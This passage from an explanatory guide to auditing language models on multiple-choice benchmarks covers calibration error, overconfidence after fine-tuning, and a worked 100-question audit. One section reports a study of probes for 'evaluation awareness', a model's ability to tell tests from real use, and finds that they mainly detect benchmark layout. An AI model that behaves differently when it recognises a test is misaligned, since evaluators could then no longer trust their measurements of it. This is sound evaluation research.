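| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.40 × 0 = 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group. However, a low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. This model is right 74% of the time, so if it reported 0.74 for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

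The result also depends on how confidence is defined. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.09, the other three letters 0.01 between them, and the rest to words that might open a sentence. B's raw probability is 0.09, but its share of the probability on letters is 0.90. If the model is right 90% of the time in such cases, the ECE is 0.81 using raw probability and zero using the share. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that papers report both under the same name. In their data the two differed by 0.149 on average, and in one case with Mistral-7B they were 0.891 and 0.066.

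Asking the model how confident it is gives a third measure of confidence. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B was right 22.7% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085 when calculated from its answer's share of the letter probabilities, but 0.625 when calculated from its stated confidence. All five main models overstated their accuracy on this benchmark by 60 to 78 percentage points. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often no worse than token probability. A model that always gave "0.9" would produce much the same pattern, since it would look calibrated on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones. Some models also failed to state a usable number. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave one for only 0.2% of the SST-2 reviews.

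Fine-tuning can make calibration worse without affecting accuracy. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data. GSM8K accuracy was 75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.145 to 0.204. The ten-pass model gave most of its answers with more than 90% confidence. It also assigned much lower probability to the reference solutions while solving just as many problems, a pattern Ruan and colleagues call over-memorisation. On mathematics benchmarks from other sources, the ten-pass model's average accuracy was 2.1 points lower than the three-pass model's.

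The training loss may explain the model's overconfidence. Once the model has memorised the training solutions, it can lower the loss further only by making their tokens more probable. It makes no errors on memorised data, so training never penalises the extra confidence.

The ECE values don't apply directly to multiple choice, because Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of all the tokens in a written solution, many of which are predictable even when the final number is wrong. But the same pressure exists when the target is a single letter. A developer selecting a model by test accuracy alone would have chosen the later version. Ruan and colleagues suggest stopping after one to four passes, or averaging the weight changes from an early and a late version. The averaged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and did better than either version on the other benchmarks, but they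 don't report its calibration.

### Probes that detect the format

All these checks assume that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. Some researchers train probes on a model's internal states to look for evidence of "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They usually train the probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real user messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

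*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether a probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detects evaluations or just their format. The probe classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluations. It also classified 94.5% of user messages as evaluations after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a benchmark layout. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without the layout had almost no effect. The probe had learned to detect the layout of benchmark questions.

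Devbunova then trained a probe on evaluation prompts and user messages, each in both conversational and benchmark-style formats, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. This shows that a probe need not depend on format, but this one may have learned to recognise the style of each source rather than evaluation itself. The conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and one model had written all the benchmark-style versions of user messages. Testing the probe on sources absent from its training would help to rule that out. The study covers one model and provides little evidence about whether larger ones can tell when someone is testing them.

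### A worked audit of 100 questions

Suppose a tester wants to know how far to trust a model that answers four-option questions with a letter. The numbers below are illustrative. The first two checks cover all 100 questions. The next two cover only the questions the model has answered correctly so far, and the last two each start from the 70 that remain.

| Check | Illustrative result | What the tester can say |
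|---|---|---|
| Read the written letters | 80 of 100 right | The model scores about 80% in this layout |
| Compare the most probable first letter with the written one | Same on 90 of 100 | First-token scoring would misreport one answer in ten |
| Reverse the order of the options | 72 of the 80 still right | Eight right answers did not survive a change that should not matter |
| Replace the letters with numbers | 70 of the 72 still right | The model can connect options to other labels |
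| Delete the right option and permit "none" | Declines on 49 of 70 and picks a wrong option on 21 | The model often picks an option when none is right, even on questions it handles well |
| Ask without options | 50 of the 70 make sense alone, and 40 of those are right | The model can usually produce the answer as well as recognise it |

The eight answers lost in the reordering are not enough to show that the model prefers certain letters. A model that knew 73 answers and guessed the other 27 would score about 80 and be right in both orders about 75 times, which is close to the result here. The tester would need to check whether the changed answers cluster on one letter or position. If they do, a correction such as PriDe might recover some of them.

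The invalid forced choices matter most if real questions sometimes lack a right option. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions lack one. The model finds the right option on 64 of the other 80, and it picks an option on six of the 20 (30%). If it never declines when a right option is present, it returns 86 letters, of which 64 (74%) are right. That figure is probably optimistic, since the 30% comes from questions the model had already answered correctly three times. If the prompt doesn't allow "none" and the model always picks a letter, the figure falls to 64%.

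The open questions need a matching model to grade the answers, and the tester should read a sample of its decisions, especially the answers it accepted. The ten failures don't show that the tested model chose the right letters by luck, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising one. The 20 questions that make no sense without options remain untested and should not count as failures.

Suppose 50 questions went through every check and 30 passed them all. The tester can report that the model was consistently right on 60% of these questions, with a margin of error of about 14 points. This measure is strict, like pass^4, but it also includes a test in which the right response changes. The 50 questions are easier than the original 100, since the model had already answered all of them correctly in several layouts. The original 100 are too few to measure calibration, because ten bins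 would hold about ten answers each, and eight right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 97%. To reduce the margin on the 60% to 5 points, the tester would need about 370 questions that reach the last check, which at these rates means starting with about 740.
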